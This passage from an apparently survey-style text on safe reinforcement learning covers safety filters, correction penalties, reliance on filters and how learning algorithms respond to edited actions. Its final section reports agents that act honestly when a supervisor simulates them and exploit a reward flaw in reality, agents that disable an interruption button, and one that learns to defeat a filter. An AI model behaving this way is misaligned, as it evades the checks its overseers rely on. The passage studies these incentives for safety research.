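Now suppose that executing v earns −(v − 2)². The reward peaks at 2, but the filter caps actions at 1, so the best possible reward is −1. A policy that always proposes the same number still does equally well with 1, 2 or 3. But suppose the policy explores by drawing each proposal from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean it can choose. With a mean of 1, half the draws fall below 1. The filter leaves these unchanged, so they earn less than −1. With a mean of 3, nearly every draw is above 1, and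 the filter changes it to exactly 1. The policy therefore earns more on average by proposing actions far outside the limit.

| Mean proposal | Expected reward | Expected reward with correction penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.52 | −1.54 |
| 2 | −1.01 | −1.13 |
| 3 | −1.00 | −1.43 |

The last column subtracts a correction penalty of 0.1 × (u − v)², which grows with the size of the edit. The best mean then moves back to about 1.76, still well outside the limit. The penalty's weight would have to exceed about 3.5 to bring the best mean down to 1 or less.

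A policy can gain by proposing unsafe actions even when the reward peaks at a safe action, if the peak is close enough to the limit and the noise is large enough. With the same noise and no penalty, the best mean lies outside the limit whenever the reward peaks above about 0.6. For the first reward, which peaks at 0.5, the noise moves the best mean from 0.5 to about 0.76, which is closer to the limit but still safe.

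The pressure toward unsafe proposals depends on the policy staying noisy. Many algorithms let the policy adjust its own standard deviation, and as that shrinks, a mean of 1 gets almost as much reward as a mean of 3. SAC counteracts this shrinkage by rewarding the policy for staying random. A mean of 3 does serve the task, because the filter then executes the best safe action almost every time.

In this illustration the reward itself favours unsafe proposals, so even a learner with perfect information would move outward. Errors in the learning algorithm can push the policy the same way. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), a paper on a legged robot on a skateboard, describes a feedback loop in which an update based on the clipped action's value nudges a Gaussian policy beyond the valid range. The proposals then spread more widely, which strengthens the nudge.

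Lin and colleagues trained a policy to assign traffic in a simulated communication network where each link could carry 50 packets per second. Higher throughput brought more reward. With a projection layer, the policy began with low traffic and broke few limits. As it raised the traffic during training, its raw proposals broke the limits more often, and it ended with a low return. In a simulated running task with a limit on total power, three standard algorithms proposed actions over the limit on more than 75% of steps. A method that Lin and colleagues designed to avoid the blocked gradient proposed actions over the limit on only 3% of steps and had the highest return.

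These results show that filtered policies can keep making unsafe proposals, and that policies can earn a high return without making them. The results are weaker evidence that the filter caused the unsafe proposals, because the network's reward favoured more traffic with or without a filter, and Lin and colleagues did not compare the proposals with those of the same policies trained without one.

### Four tasks without a remedy

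Markgraf and colleagues tested how much aliasing matters in four simulated tasks. Two were balancing tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a quadrotor, where the target was at the centre of the safe set. In the third, a point robot had to reach a goal with at least one obstacle in the way, so the best safe path ran close to unsafe regions. In the fourth, a controller ran a building's battery and heat pump to keep the temperature steady while saving on electricity. Whether the safety and task objectives aligned in this case depended on whether steady temperature or electricity savings mattered more at the time.

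Markgraf and colleagues used two learning algorithms. TD3 has a deterministic policy and a critic that values actions, so both kinds of damage can affect it. A2C has a stochastic policy and a critic that values only states. They prove that A2C makes identical updates whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy, so the table has one A2C column for both. They trained each version seven times. The table gives the mean return, where less negative is better, followed by the mean number of filter interventions per test episode.

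| Task | TD3, filter in environment | TD3, filter in policy | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 / 0.01 | −10.5 / 4.1 | −177.1 / 170.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 / 194.2 | −66.3 / 199.7 | −66.1 / 199.9 |
| Navigation | −34.2 / 83.9 | −51.3 / 81.7 | −19.5 / 56.9 |
| Energy | −16.1 / 17.2 | −26.5 / 23.0 | −14.1 / 17.5 |

With the filter in the environment, TD3's pendulum policy triggered almost no interventions, which shows that a policy can learn to propose safe actions without a penalty. The quadrotor is the clearest example of indifference to whether proposals are safe. Its target lies deep inside the safe set, so the task gives little reason to propose unsafe actions, yet the filter intervened nearly 200 times per episode for both algorithms. In the navigation task, frequent interventions are less surprising, because the best safe action is usually at the boundary and the most direct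 one is beyond it.

For TD3, putting the filter in the policy gave a clearly lower return in three of the four tasks. Several of those training runs failed to converge. This fits the theory, because the blocked gradient affects every edit, while an imperfect critic may still give a useful signal.

### Penalties that bring proposals back

When the filter is in the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a correction penalty, w‖u − v‖², from the reward. In the first clipping example, a weight of 0.1 would lower the value of proposing 2 from −0.25 to −0.35, and the value of proposing 3 from −0.25 to −0.65. The critic would no longer be flat, and its slope would point inward. With such a penalty at a weight of 0.3, all four of Kushwaha and Biron's stalled runs recovered to a return of at least 134. At a weight of 1, one of them recovered only partly.

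A reward penalty can't restore the blocked gradient, because its signal still passes through the same rank-deficient matrix. Researchers therefore add a term that bypasses the filter and acts on the raw proposal. The simplest is a per-sample loss, w‖u − v‖², added to the policy's loss at each step. Markgraf and colleagues point out that this can bring a proposal to the boundary but not inside it.

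In the clipping example, suppose the policy proposes 2, the limit is 1 and the best action is 0.5. If w is 1, the loss is (u − 1)² and its slope is 2(u − 1). With a step size of 0.1, each update removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the limit, so the proposal goes from 2 to 1.8, then 1.64, and after 50 updates it is within about 0.00002 of the limit. The task's gradient would pull the proposal on to 0.5, but it is blocked as long as the proposal is above the limit. Noise or momentum in the updates could carry the proposal across, but the loss alone never does.

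Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a penalty critic, a second critic that estimates the total discounted penalty from now on, given the current proposal. A proposal at the boundary needs no edit now, but it may lead to states where later proposals do. The estimated penalty can therefore keep falling as the proposal moves further inside the boundary, which takes the policy into the region where the task gradient works again. In a one-step episode, an accurate penalty critic would equal the per-sample loss, so its advantage must come from counting future edits.

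They tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 for each remedy. The next table shows the weight with the highest mean return in each case, again with the return followed by the number of interventions.

| Task | TD3, reward penalty | TD3, per-sample loss | TD3, penalty critic | A2C, reward penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −13.2 / 0.03 | −8.1 / 1.3 | −7.5 / 16.5 | −24.6 / 0.5 |
| Quadrotor | −42.8 / 45.9 | −49.3 / 192.5 | −44.3 / 134.9 | −50.3 / 64.0 |
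| Navigation | −32.7 / 80.0 | −26.1 / 44.0 | −31.0 / 42.6 | −22.0 / 66.4 |
| Energy | −18.7 / 3.1 | −13.6 / 15.8 | −12.6 / 11.7 | −13.4 / 2.2 |

With the filter inside the policy, both remedies raised TD3's return in every task. The penalty critic did better than the per-sample loss in the two balancing tasks and the energy task, where the best action is often inside the safe action set. The per-sample loss did better in the navigation task, where the best action is usually on the boundary. Moving inside the set is no advantage there, and the simpler loss reaches the boundary more efficiently. This pattern matches the theory, but the gaps between the two remedies are small compared with the spread across runs. In the pendulum task, for example, the means differ by 0.6 and both standard deviations are about 6.

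A higher return did not always come with safer proposals. With the per-sample loss, the quadrotor's return rose from −66.3 to −49.3, while the filter still intervened 192.5 times per episode. One would expect this if the proposals had moved close to the boundary without crossing it, although the number of interventions does not measure the size of the edits. For the pendulum, the penalty critic gave the best return of any TD3 version but raised the number of interventions from 4.1 to 16.5.

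Safer proposals could also lower the return. In the energy task, TD3 with a reward penalty of weight 1 triggered no interventions, but its return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. For A2C in the same task, however, a penalty of weight 2 cut interventions from 17.5 to 2.2 and slightly improved the return.

In the navigation task, heavier penalties had the opposite of the intended effect. A2C's interventions rose from 56.9 without a penalty to 97.4 at a weight of 0.5 and to 100 at weights of 1 and 2, while its return fell from −19.5 to −56.1. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty to balancing the task against safety. Interventions may have risen because the penalty depends on the size of the edits and not on their number. A policy that got stuck beside an obstacle and proposed a slightly unsafe action at every step would incur only a small penalty while triggering constant interventions.

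The results favour tuning the penalty for each task. They also limit what a designer can conclude from the optimality theorem. Putting the filter in the environment and putting it in the policy have the same best achievable return, but the two versions often learned very different policies. With the remedies, putting the filter in the policy matched or beat putting it in the environment with a penalty, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long.

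### Blending the proposal with a safe action

Another approach is to avoid sudden edits altogether. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, propose a method called AutoSafe, which executes a weighted average of the policy's proposal and the action of a fallback policy:

v = (1 − λ)u + λ u_safe

As in the F-16 filter, the fallback's weight λ rises toward the limit, from close to 0 deep inside the safe set to 1 at the boundary. The filter also alters proposals that were already safe, so it is not a minimal-edit filter.

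In a given state, the executed action changes by 1 − λ for each unit of change in the proposal. Changes in every direction get through, including the one that projection blocks, but all are weakened. The amount of weakening depends on a sharpness parameter p, which the policy learns. With AutoSafe's formula for λ and p = 5, about 92% of the signal gets through in a state halfway to the boundary, and about 40% when only a tenth of the safety margin is left. If the monitor detects an imminent violation, λ is set to 1 and the signal is zero, as with a hard override. Blending therefore helps the policy learn from the approach to an emergency, but gives the proposal no direct signal during the emergency.

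The restored signal also need not point toward safer proposals. If λ is 0.5, the fallback action is 0 and the task requires 0.8, the policy can get exactly 0.8 by proposing 1.6. Exaggerating a proposal beyond the boundary gains nothing under a closest-action filter unless there is noise to cancel, but under a blend it directly changes the executed action, up to the limits of the actuators.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues report a related adjustment. They trained a cart-pole system to balance at a target 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m from the point that the fallback policy steered toward. The farther the target was from that point, the higher the p that the policy learned. A higher p delays the blending and leaves the proposal with more control, but the policy still learned to stay within the safe region. With a hard override, interventions fell at first, but for the 0.1 and 0.2 m targets they levelled off after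 about 20,000 steps, while the critic's errors grew sharply.

Across four simulated tasks, AutoSafe had no safety violations in the main comparison and the highest return in two of them. In one of those two, a quadrotor task, its return was 740.8, compared with 17.5 for the hard override and 132.4 for a CBF-based projection. These results are better evidence against last-moment overrides than against minimal edits, because the projection's optimisation problem often had no solution near the boundary, and Cao, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the projection.

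## What a policy does when its filter is removed

Removing a filter shows what happens when the system carries out the unsafe actions a policy proposes, whereas the number of interventions shows only how often the policy proposes them. Some policies keep working without the filter, but others show reliance, meaning they perform well or safely only when the filter they trained with is present.

### A drone on a figure-eight path

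Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, to measure how much a policy relied on its filter. The policy set the thrust of the four rotors 50 times a second and had to fly the drone once around a figure eight in five seconds. The reward at each step was exp(−2d²), where d was the drone's distance in metres from its target position. A perfect flight of 250 steps would therefore have a return of 250, and one that stayed a metre off would have a return of about 34.

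The limits on the drone's position were 5% tighter than the path, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break them. Speed, tilt and rotation rate had limits too. The filter used a model of the drone to search for a sequence of 20 commands that started as close as possible to the proposed action, respected the limits, and ended in a state that a backup controller could keep safe. It executed the first command and repeated the search at the next step.

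Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. One group trained behind the filter, started every episode from a state that the filter could keep safe, and received a correction penalty of w‖u − v‖². A baseline group trained without any of these. Each version was trained with five random seeds and tested from 100 starting states. The returns below exclude the penalty, and the figures after ± show the spread.

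| Training | Penalty weight w | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| Behind the filter | 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| Behind the filter | 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| Behind the filter | 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |
| No filter or penalty | none | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 |

At weights of 0.1 and 1, the policies could hardly fly without the filter. The drone would earn a return of 11.2 from about a fifth of a second of perfect tracking. The filter also restricted tilt and rotation, so it may have been keeping the drone upright as well as inside its limits, but the experiment did not test this.

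The problem is not visible in the filtered returns, which differ by only about 6% across the four weights and are highest at weight 1. A designer who tuned the penalty for performance with the filter on would therefore choose a policy that cannot fly without it. Raising the weight to 10 lowers the filtered return by 3.4 points, well within the spread, and brings the average unfiltered return up to the same level.

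The penalty weight has to be large enough for the penalty to matter relative to the task reward. If the squared size of an edit is 0.01, the penalty is 0.001 points at a weight of 0.1 and 1 point at a weight of 100, which equals the reward for a step of perfect tracking. The right weight depends on the units of the actions and rewards, so 10 is not a general recommendation. A weight of 0.3 was enough for Kushwaha and Biron.

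Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that an optimal policy would never trigger a correction, because it could propose the corrected action itself and avoid the penalty. They add that training isn't guaranteed to reach such a policy. The argument also depends on the policy being able to choose its proposals exactly, but PPO explores at random. In the earlier clipping example, a noisy policy did best when its average proposal was outside the limit, unless the penalty was heavy. This may partly explain why the small penalty weights failed.

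At a weight of 10, removing the filter leaves the average return unchanged but raises the spread from 14 to 50. None of the five policies can have failed on every flight, since the average would then be at most about 200. A small share of failures across many flights fits the results better. For example, if 5% of flights failed almost completely, with a return of about 10, and the rest returned about 222, the average and the spread would both be close to the reported values. Most flights would then have gone better without the filter. The published averages can't confirm this, and five training runs are too few to show how reliably a weight of 10 would work. At a weight of 100, the spread is much smaller, but the filtered return is about 12 points below the best.

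No version broke the limits during testing with the filter, but every version did without it, although heavier penalties reduced the number of violations. The violations alone don't show reliance on the filter, because the baseline policies also broke the limits and the path lies partly outside them. The baseline policies did better without the filter than with it, as one would expect, since they had never learned to work with it.

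The drone study comes close to showing that training behind a filter makes a policy rely on it, but the filtered group also had safe starting states and a penalty.

### Training with a filter in order to remove it

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, made a cleaner comparison. Their aim was to use a filter in training and then deploy the policy without it, because humanoid robots have limited computing power and noisy estimates of their own state. During training, a CBF filter corrects the policy's proposals with the one-line projection formula, and the reward includes a barrier-based term with two parts. One part depends on how the raw proposal compares with the CBF condition. The other is

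exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²) − 1,

which is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the edit grows. In their navigation task σ was 0.5. Before weighting, an edit of size 0.5 costs 0.63, an edit of 1 costs 0.98, and an edit of 2 costs just under 1. This penalty therefore distinguishes safe proposals from unsafe ones but hardly distinguishes a large edit from a very large one.

Yang and colleagues trained four versions of a policy to steer a simulated robot past obstacles to a goal on a flat plane, then tested each version in 1,000 random environments.

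| Training | Success with filter (%) | Success without filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Barrier reward only | not reported | 91.9 |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4 |

The filter-only policy succeeded in 98.8% of environments with its filter and 38.7% without it, which is worse than the 51.4% for the policy trained with neither the filter nor the barrier reward. The two policies had the same task reward, so the filter made the difference. This is probably because the reward penalized collisions, and a policy that trains behind a working filter has almost none to learn from. Yang and colleagues report only one success rate for each version, so some of the gap could come from variation between training runs, but the gap is much too large to be explained by which test environments happened to be chosen.

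The barrier reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement in unfiltered performance. Training with the filter as well raised success only from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was larger when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion during training, with 87.6% success for the reward alone and 91.7% for the reward and filter together. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it sped up learning and prevented violations.

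Even the policy with both failed more often once its filter was removed, in about 7% of environments instead of 1%. A policy can therefore learn most of what a filter enforces and still be safer with the filter on.

Yang and colleagues ran policies trained with both the CBF filter and the CBF reward on a Unitree G1 humanoid, with no filter running. The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, where it caught its feet and stumbled under a policy trained without the CBF additions. These demonstrations show that the method can work on a real robot, but they are weaker evidence of what the filter contributed, because the researchers did not test the filter-only or reward-only policies on the robot.

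A policy can learn to do its filter's job only if it has the information the job requires. *PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026) trained a humanoid to dodge balls with CBF guidance that covered its whole body. One version did best when the policy knew the ball's exact state. When the policy had only a fixed camera and the CBF was present only in training, performance fell. It recovered when the robot had either a camera mount that followed the ball or a runtime filter with information the policy lacked. A lighter version succeeded on 95% of real throws.

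### Removing the filter from a team of robots

The barrier reward was much less effective in a harder setting. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) simulated robots that start on a circle and must cross to the opposite side, past obstacles and one another. A central CBF filter corrected all the robots' actions during training. The table shows the results without the filter for three robots and four obstacles, when each robot could sense only its surroundings.

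| Training behind the filter | Episodes with a collision (%) | Robots reaching their goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| SAC with barrier reward (CBF-RL) | 44.0 | 11.4 |
| Learning from executed actions only | 8.0 | 99.9 |
| The same, with distillation | 0.0 | 93.4 |

SAC recorded no collisions during training but collided in nearly every episode once the filter was removed. CBF-RL's barrier reward cut collisions by more than half, but most robots no longer reached their goals. CBF-RL reached at most 13% of goals even with the filter on, so removing the filter did not cause the low goal rate. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that the barrier reward penalises approaching any obstacle or robot, and every route through a crowded crossing approaches one.

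This test differs from the original method. Yang and colleagues used PPO, and their published formula adds reward for exceeding the CBF condition, while Gadipudi and colleagues used SAC and deducted reward for falling short of it. Gadipudi and colleagues also tried only three weights, with one training run each, and the heaviest had the fewest collisions. A lighter one might have let more robots through. CBF-RL also did well in their single-robot tests, colliding in at most 4% of episodes.

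As a remedy, Gadipudi and colleagues use distillation, which here means training the policy to copy the filter. A policy that trains behind a filter rarely gets dangerously close to anything, so its data contain few examples of what to do when that happens. They generate such situations artificially, such as a robot just in front of an obstacle and moving toward it. A simple goal-seeking controller proposes an action, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to output the corrected action. No robot has to carry out an unsafe action. Across six simulated settings, the policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without the filter.

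For robots that set their velocity directly, a short calculation shows how accurate the copy has to be. Let ν be the amount by which a proposal falls short of the CBF condition, so that ḣ ≥ −αh − ν. Over a time step Δt, this gives

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt)h − Δt ν.

Each step shrinks the effect of earlier shortfalls by the factor 1 − αΔt. If the robot starts in the safe set and ν never exceeds some value ν̄, the shortfalls add up to at most

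Δt ν̄ [1 + (1 − αΔt) + (1 − αΔt)² + …] = ν̄/α.

So h never falls below −ν̄/α, however long the robot runs. In the experiments, α was 3 per second and the filter kept a margin of 7.5 cm around obstacles, so a shortfall of just under 0.225 m/s at every step would not cause a collision with an obstacle. This bound does not protect the wall robot that always proposes 1 m/s, because its shortfall keeps growing after it crosses the edge of the safe set. For robots that control their acceleration, as in the table, the corresponding bound leaves little or no margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues relied on the tests.

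They also tested their policies without the filter every 10,000 steps during training. The filtered robots never collided, but the same policies without the filter collided in almost every episode at first. For the accelerating robots, the collision rate fell below 20% within 80,000 steps and settled near 5%. These policies could observe the whole scene, which was less safe than local sensing. In simulation, such tests are easy to run and reveal reliance on the filter that a collision-free training record would not show.

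Learning to act safely without the filter somewhat reduced task performance, and the safety did not fully carry over to larger teams. When Gadipudi and colleagues ran the three-robot policy with 16 robots and two obstacles, 7% of episodes had a collision. Cutting the distillation weight to a fifth raised the share of robots reaching their goals in the original setting from 93.4% to 97.9%, but it also raised the collision rate in the 16-robot test from 7% to 36%. On real Crazyflie drones, 17 of 18 unfiltered flights ended with every drone at its goal and no contact. In the other, the policy steered two drones into each other.

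### Whether reliance matters if the filter stays

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reply that a policy's reliance on its filter is not a problem if the filter is still there at deployment, and they advise against removing it. Oh and colleagues' optimality theorem supports this view as long as the policy keeps its filter. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) states the same condition for policies trained with a filter.

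The drone results fit this view, since the policies that could not fly without the filter had the highest returns with it on. It is still unclear how often a real filter stays on, works correctly and matches the system it protects.

Even a short outage can make reliance on a filter dangerous. If the filter fails for a tenth of a second when the two wall robots are 5 cm from the wall, the one that always proposes 1 m/s hits the wall at full speed halfway through the outage, while the one that slows down by itself moves about half a centimetre. Such outages are plausible for a filter that depends on communication. The central filter of Gadipudi and colleagues needs every robot's state and proposed action, so a lost radio link could interrupt it. For a team of 20 robots, solving its optimisation problem also takes 16.9 of the 50 milliseconds available per step.

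A policy can also be unsafe with its filter still on, if the filter is wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy through a filter that ignored the limit on acceleration in their point-on-a-line task. With a cautious setting of the filter, 99.95% of episodes were safe. With a looser setting, no episodes were safe, even though the policy ran with the same filter it had trained with. The unsafe policy's return was −187, well above the best safe return of −219, so a designer looking only at returns would have seen an improvement.

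Errors in a filter's model matter most for policies that depend on the filter. Kushwaha and Biron built a CBF filter on a model learned from data and added a margin meant to cover the model's error on 95% of steps. The margin achieved this for the policy that had collected the data, but for policies trained with reinforcement learning it covered as few as 3% of steps in the quadrotor tasks. Coverage tended to be worse the more a policy's actions differed from those in the data. More varied data raised coverage on these tasks to between 88% and 96%.

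A model error larger than the margin does harm only when the executed action has little slack in the filter's constraint, so a policy that stays well inside the limit can be safe behind an inaccurate filter. But minimal edits leave no slack, so a policy that keeps proposing unsafe actions needs the filter's model to be accurate at almost every step.

Kushwaha and Biron test the policy and filter together. They freeze both, run fresh episodes, and use the number of unsafe ones to bound the probability of failure. For example, 300 episodes without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. This doesn't measure what the policy would do without the filter, but it directly tests the assumption behind the reply, at least under the conditions of those episodes.

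A reliant policy can adapt to a changed limit if engineers update the filter. The robot that always proposes 1 m/s slows down if they tighten the limit and speeds up if they relax it, whereas a policy that has learned the old limit may keep to it even after it is relaxed. The reliant policy can still perform badly if the new filter replaces unsafe actions differently. The drone policies tolerated a small change of this sort. In training, the filter minimised the change to only the next action. In testing, it minimised the change to the next two actions, and the filtered returns were still high.

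Policies trained with a filter also transferred well to a real drone. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained new policies in simulation to fly a flat figure eight, then flew each version five times with a filter whose model they had refitted to real flight data. The maximum return was 375. Policies trained with the filter scored 314.2 at a penalty weight of 0.1, 316.1 at 1 and 305.5 at 10, compared with 263.5 for policies trained with no filter or penalty. A light penalty therefore did not hurt performance on the real drone when a suitable filter was in place. The study reports no unfiltered results for these policies, so it is unclear how much they relied on the filter.

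A designer can also keep the filter and train the policy to work without it. In the CBF-RL navigation task, this combination had the highest success rate, at 99.0%. For the simulated drone, a penalty weight of 10 instead of 1 prevented most of the collapse without the filter and lowered the filtered return by less than 2%, a small loss for protection against an outage. In the crowded crossing, the barrier reward kept most robots from reaching their goals even with the filter on, so too much performance would be lost there without a better method, such as distillation.

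## Whether the learning algorithm notices the edit

Two algorithms trained with the same filter can learn different policies. One policy may avoid the places where the filter intervenes, while the other behaves as if there were no filter. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the result depends on what the algorithm optimises and which action it records.

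### A decision process with edited actions

Langlois and Everitt add a modification rule, P_A(a | π, s), to the ordinary Markov decision process. It gives the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the policy is π. They call π, which produces the proposed actions, the virtual policy. The empirical policy, π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s), describes the actions executed after any edits.

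A safety filter is a simple case because its edit depends only on the state and the proposed action. Other edits can depend on the whole policy. For example, a supervisor might run the policy in a simulation and, if it misbehaves, block it in reality.

An invented example shows how the algorithms differ. A delivery robot earns 6 for taking a detour. If it takes a corridor instead, it earns 10 for going fast or 4 for going slow. Going fast is unsafe, but the reward does not reflect this. The filter replaces fast with slow nine times out of ten, so a robot that proposes fast in the corridor earns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 on average. The filter therefore makes the detour the better route, whereas the corridor would be better without it.

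### Four algorithms in the corridor

Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward. They use no model of what happens between the policy and the reward, so the totals already include the filter's effects. Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy maximises total reward exactly when it is optimal for the process with the edits included, so a successful search would choose the detour.

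Q-learning instead estimates the value of each action from the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here a is the executed action. The maximum covers every next action, including those the filter would replace, and the modification rule does not appear. The solution is therefore optimal for the process without edits. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, Q-learning values the corridor at 10, so the robot enters it and proposes fast, but earns only 4.6 on average. More training doesn't correct this, because the algorithm credits 10 to fast when the filter allows fast, and credits 4 to slow when the filter replaces it.

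Sarsa, another standard algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of one next action. When a filter edits actions, this could be the proposed action or the executed one, so Langlois and Everitt define two versions. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the policy. Like Q-learning, it values the corridor at 10, and it learns the same policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed next action, values the corridor at 4.6 and learns to take the detour.

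Empirical Sarsa accounts for future edits but not for an edit to the current action. If the robot ended up in the corridor, it would still propose fast, because fast earns 10 when executed, even if triggering the filter carried a heavy penalty. Langlois and Everitt show that for some modification rules no policy satisfies empirical Sarsa's objective.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) linked indifference to interruptions with off-policy learning, which can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns on-policy and still ignores the edits.

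### Incentives to avoid edits

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives to avoid edits that training can create. An adversarial state incentive favours policies that steer toward states where edits constrain them less, while an adversarial policy incentive favours policies that avoid triggering an edit at the current step. Direct reward maximisation creates both, empirical Sarsa creates only the state incentive, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa create neither.

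These "adversarial" incentives can produce behaviour that a designer wants, such as taking the detour or proposing a safe action to avoid a correction penalty. But they can also favour disabling or misleading the filter. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a trained filter.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that adaptation to the effects of actions usually happens in training. A filter added only at deployment therefore creates neither incentive.

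Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a small problem with a supervisor. The agent chose to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it was sent to the other one. Completing the task honestly earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 more in either place. If the agent entered reality, the supervisor first simulated its policy and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw. An aborted task earned −3. Each algorithm's learned policy was the same in all 100 training runs. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules.

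| Algorithm | Chosen setting | Behaviour in simulation | Proposal in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality would average a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by completing the task honestly in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning and virtual Sarsa policies arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their constant failed attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. Few interventions can therefore mean either that a policy has become safe or that it has learned what the supervisor checks. The second is less likely with a filter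 that checks every real action than with a supervisor that checks only a simulation.

They also adapted two of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, simple tasks in which an agent moves between squares. In one, a square on the way to the goal had a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode, but the agent could take a longer path and press a button that disabled the interruption. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which 90% of its actions were random.

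Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the button alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but used the button to disable the interruption. Virtual Sarsa's result with the button is less clear, because individual runs fluctuated between leaving it alone and disabling the interruption. Whether an algorithm should account for an edit depends on whether the edit is oversight or damage. Designers would want an agent to ignore the interruption and avoid the whisky, and none of the algorithms did both.

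### Recording the proposed or the executed action

The Q-learning robot in the corridor example recorded executed actions. Suppose it instead records the proposed action, together with the reward and next state that followed from the executed action, while the algorithm, filter and rewards stay the same. Fast is then worth 4.6, so the corridor is also worth 4.6 and the robot now takes the detour.

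If the learner records the actions the policy proposes, it trains on the filtered process in Oh and colleagues' theorem, so Q-learning accounts for the edit. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the edit depends solely on the state and the action the policy chooses there, as it does for a safety filter. The supervisor in the simulation test does not meet this condition, because its decision depends on what the policy does in other states.

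Researchers disagree about which action to record. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on executed actions, because otherwise it attributes outcomes to actions that never happened. In *Recovery RL* (2020), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues train their task policy on proposed actions instead. When a learned critic predicts danger, a fallback policy takes over, and they replace the executed action with the task policy's proposal in the recorded data. They argue that without this relabelling, the task policy can't connect its proposal with the outcome and may keep making the same unsafe proposal. In a simulated task of lifting a block without toppling others, their method rarely succeeded without relabelling.

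The two recommendations concern different quantities. Data on executed actions show what an action does in the world, while data on proposed actions show what happens when the policy proposes it. Problems arise when an algorithm learns the values of executed actions and then uses those values to choose which actions to propose.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes updating the learner on both the executed action and the blocked proposal. The executed action receives the reward it earned. The blocked proposal receives either the same reward, which leads to action aliasing, or a punishment. Punishment discourages unsafe proposals but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them, so the filter has to stay on in both cases.

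Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the options on a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each, using either closest-action projection or replacement with a random safe action. They tested four records:

- the proposed action with the reward that the executed action earned
- the same record with a penalty for unsafe proposals
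- the executed action with its reward
- both the penalised proposal and the executed action

Averaged over the algorithms, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both kinds of filter. Recording the executed action improved results with projection but worsened them with random replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that random replacement changes actions more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. The harm was most noticeable with PPO, which is designed for data from the current policy. They recommend using the penalty where possible and recording executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

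The algorithm has to assign the penalty to the proposed action. In the corridor, if each edit carries a penalty of 3 and the algorithm records the executed action, it credits slow with 4 − 3 = 1 whenever the filter replaces fast. The penalty then lowers the estimated value of the safe action and leaves the value of fast at 10.

### When unsafe actions are never executed

If an algorithm ignores the filter's edits, it learns a policy that is optimal for the unfiltered task, so the reward determines whether that policy relies on the filter for safety. If the task rewards an unsafe action, as the corridor does, the policy will keep proposing it indefinitely. With a collision penalty that made fast earn −10 on average, Q-learning would instead learn to propose slow and take the detour, and its policy would be safe even without the filter.

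In both cases the algorithm needs data on what the unsafe action does. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs assume tabular learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each state. The proofs also require the system to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A perfect filter violates this condition because it never lets the system execute an unsafe action.

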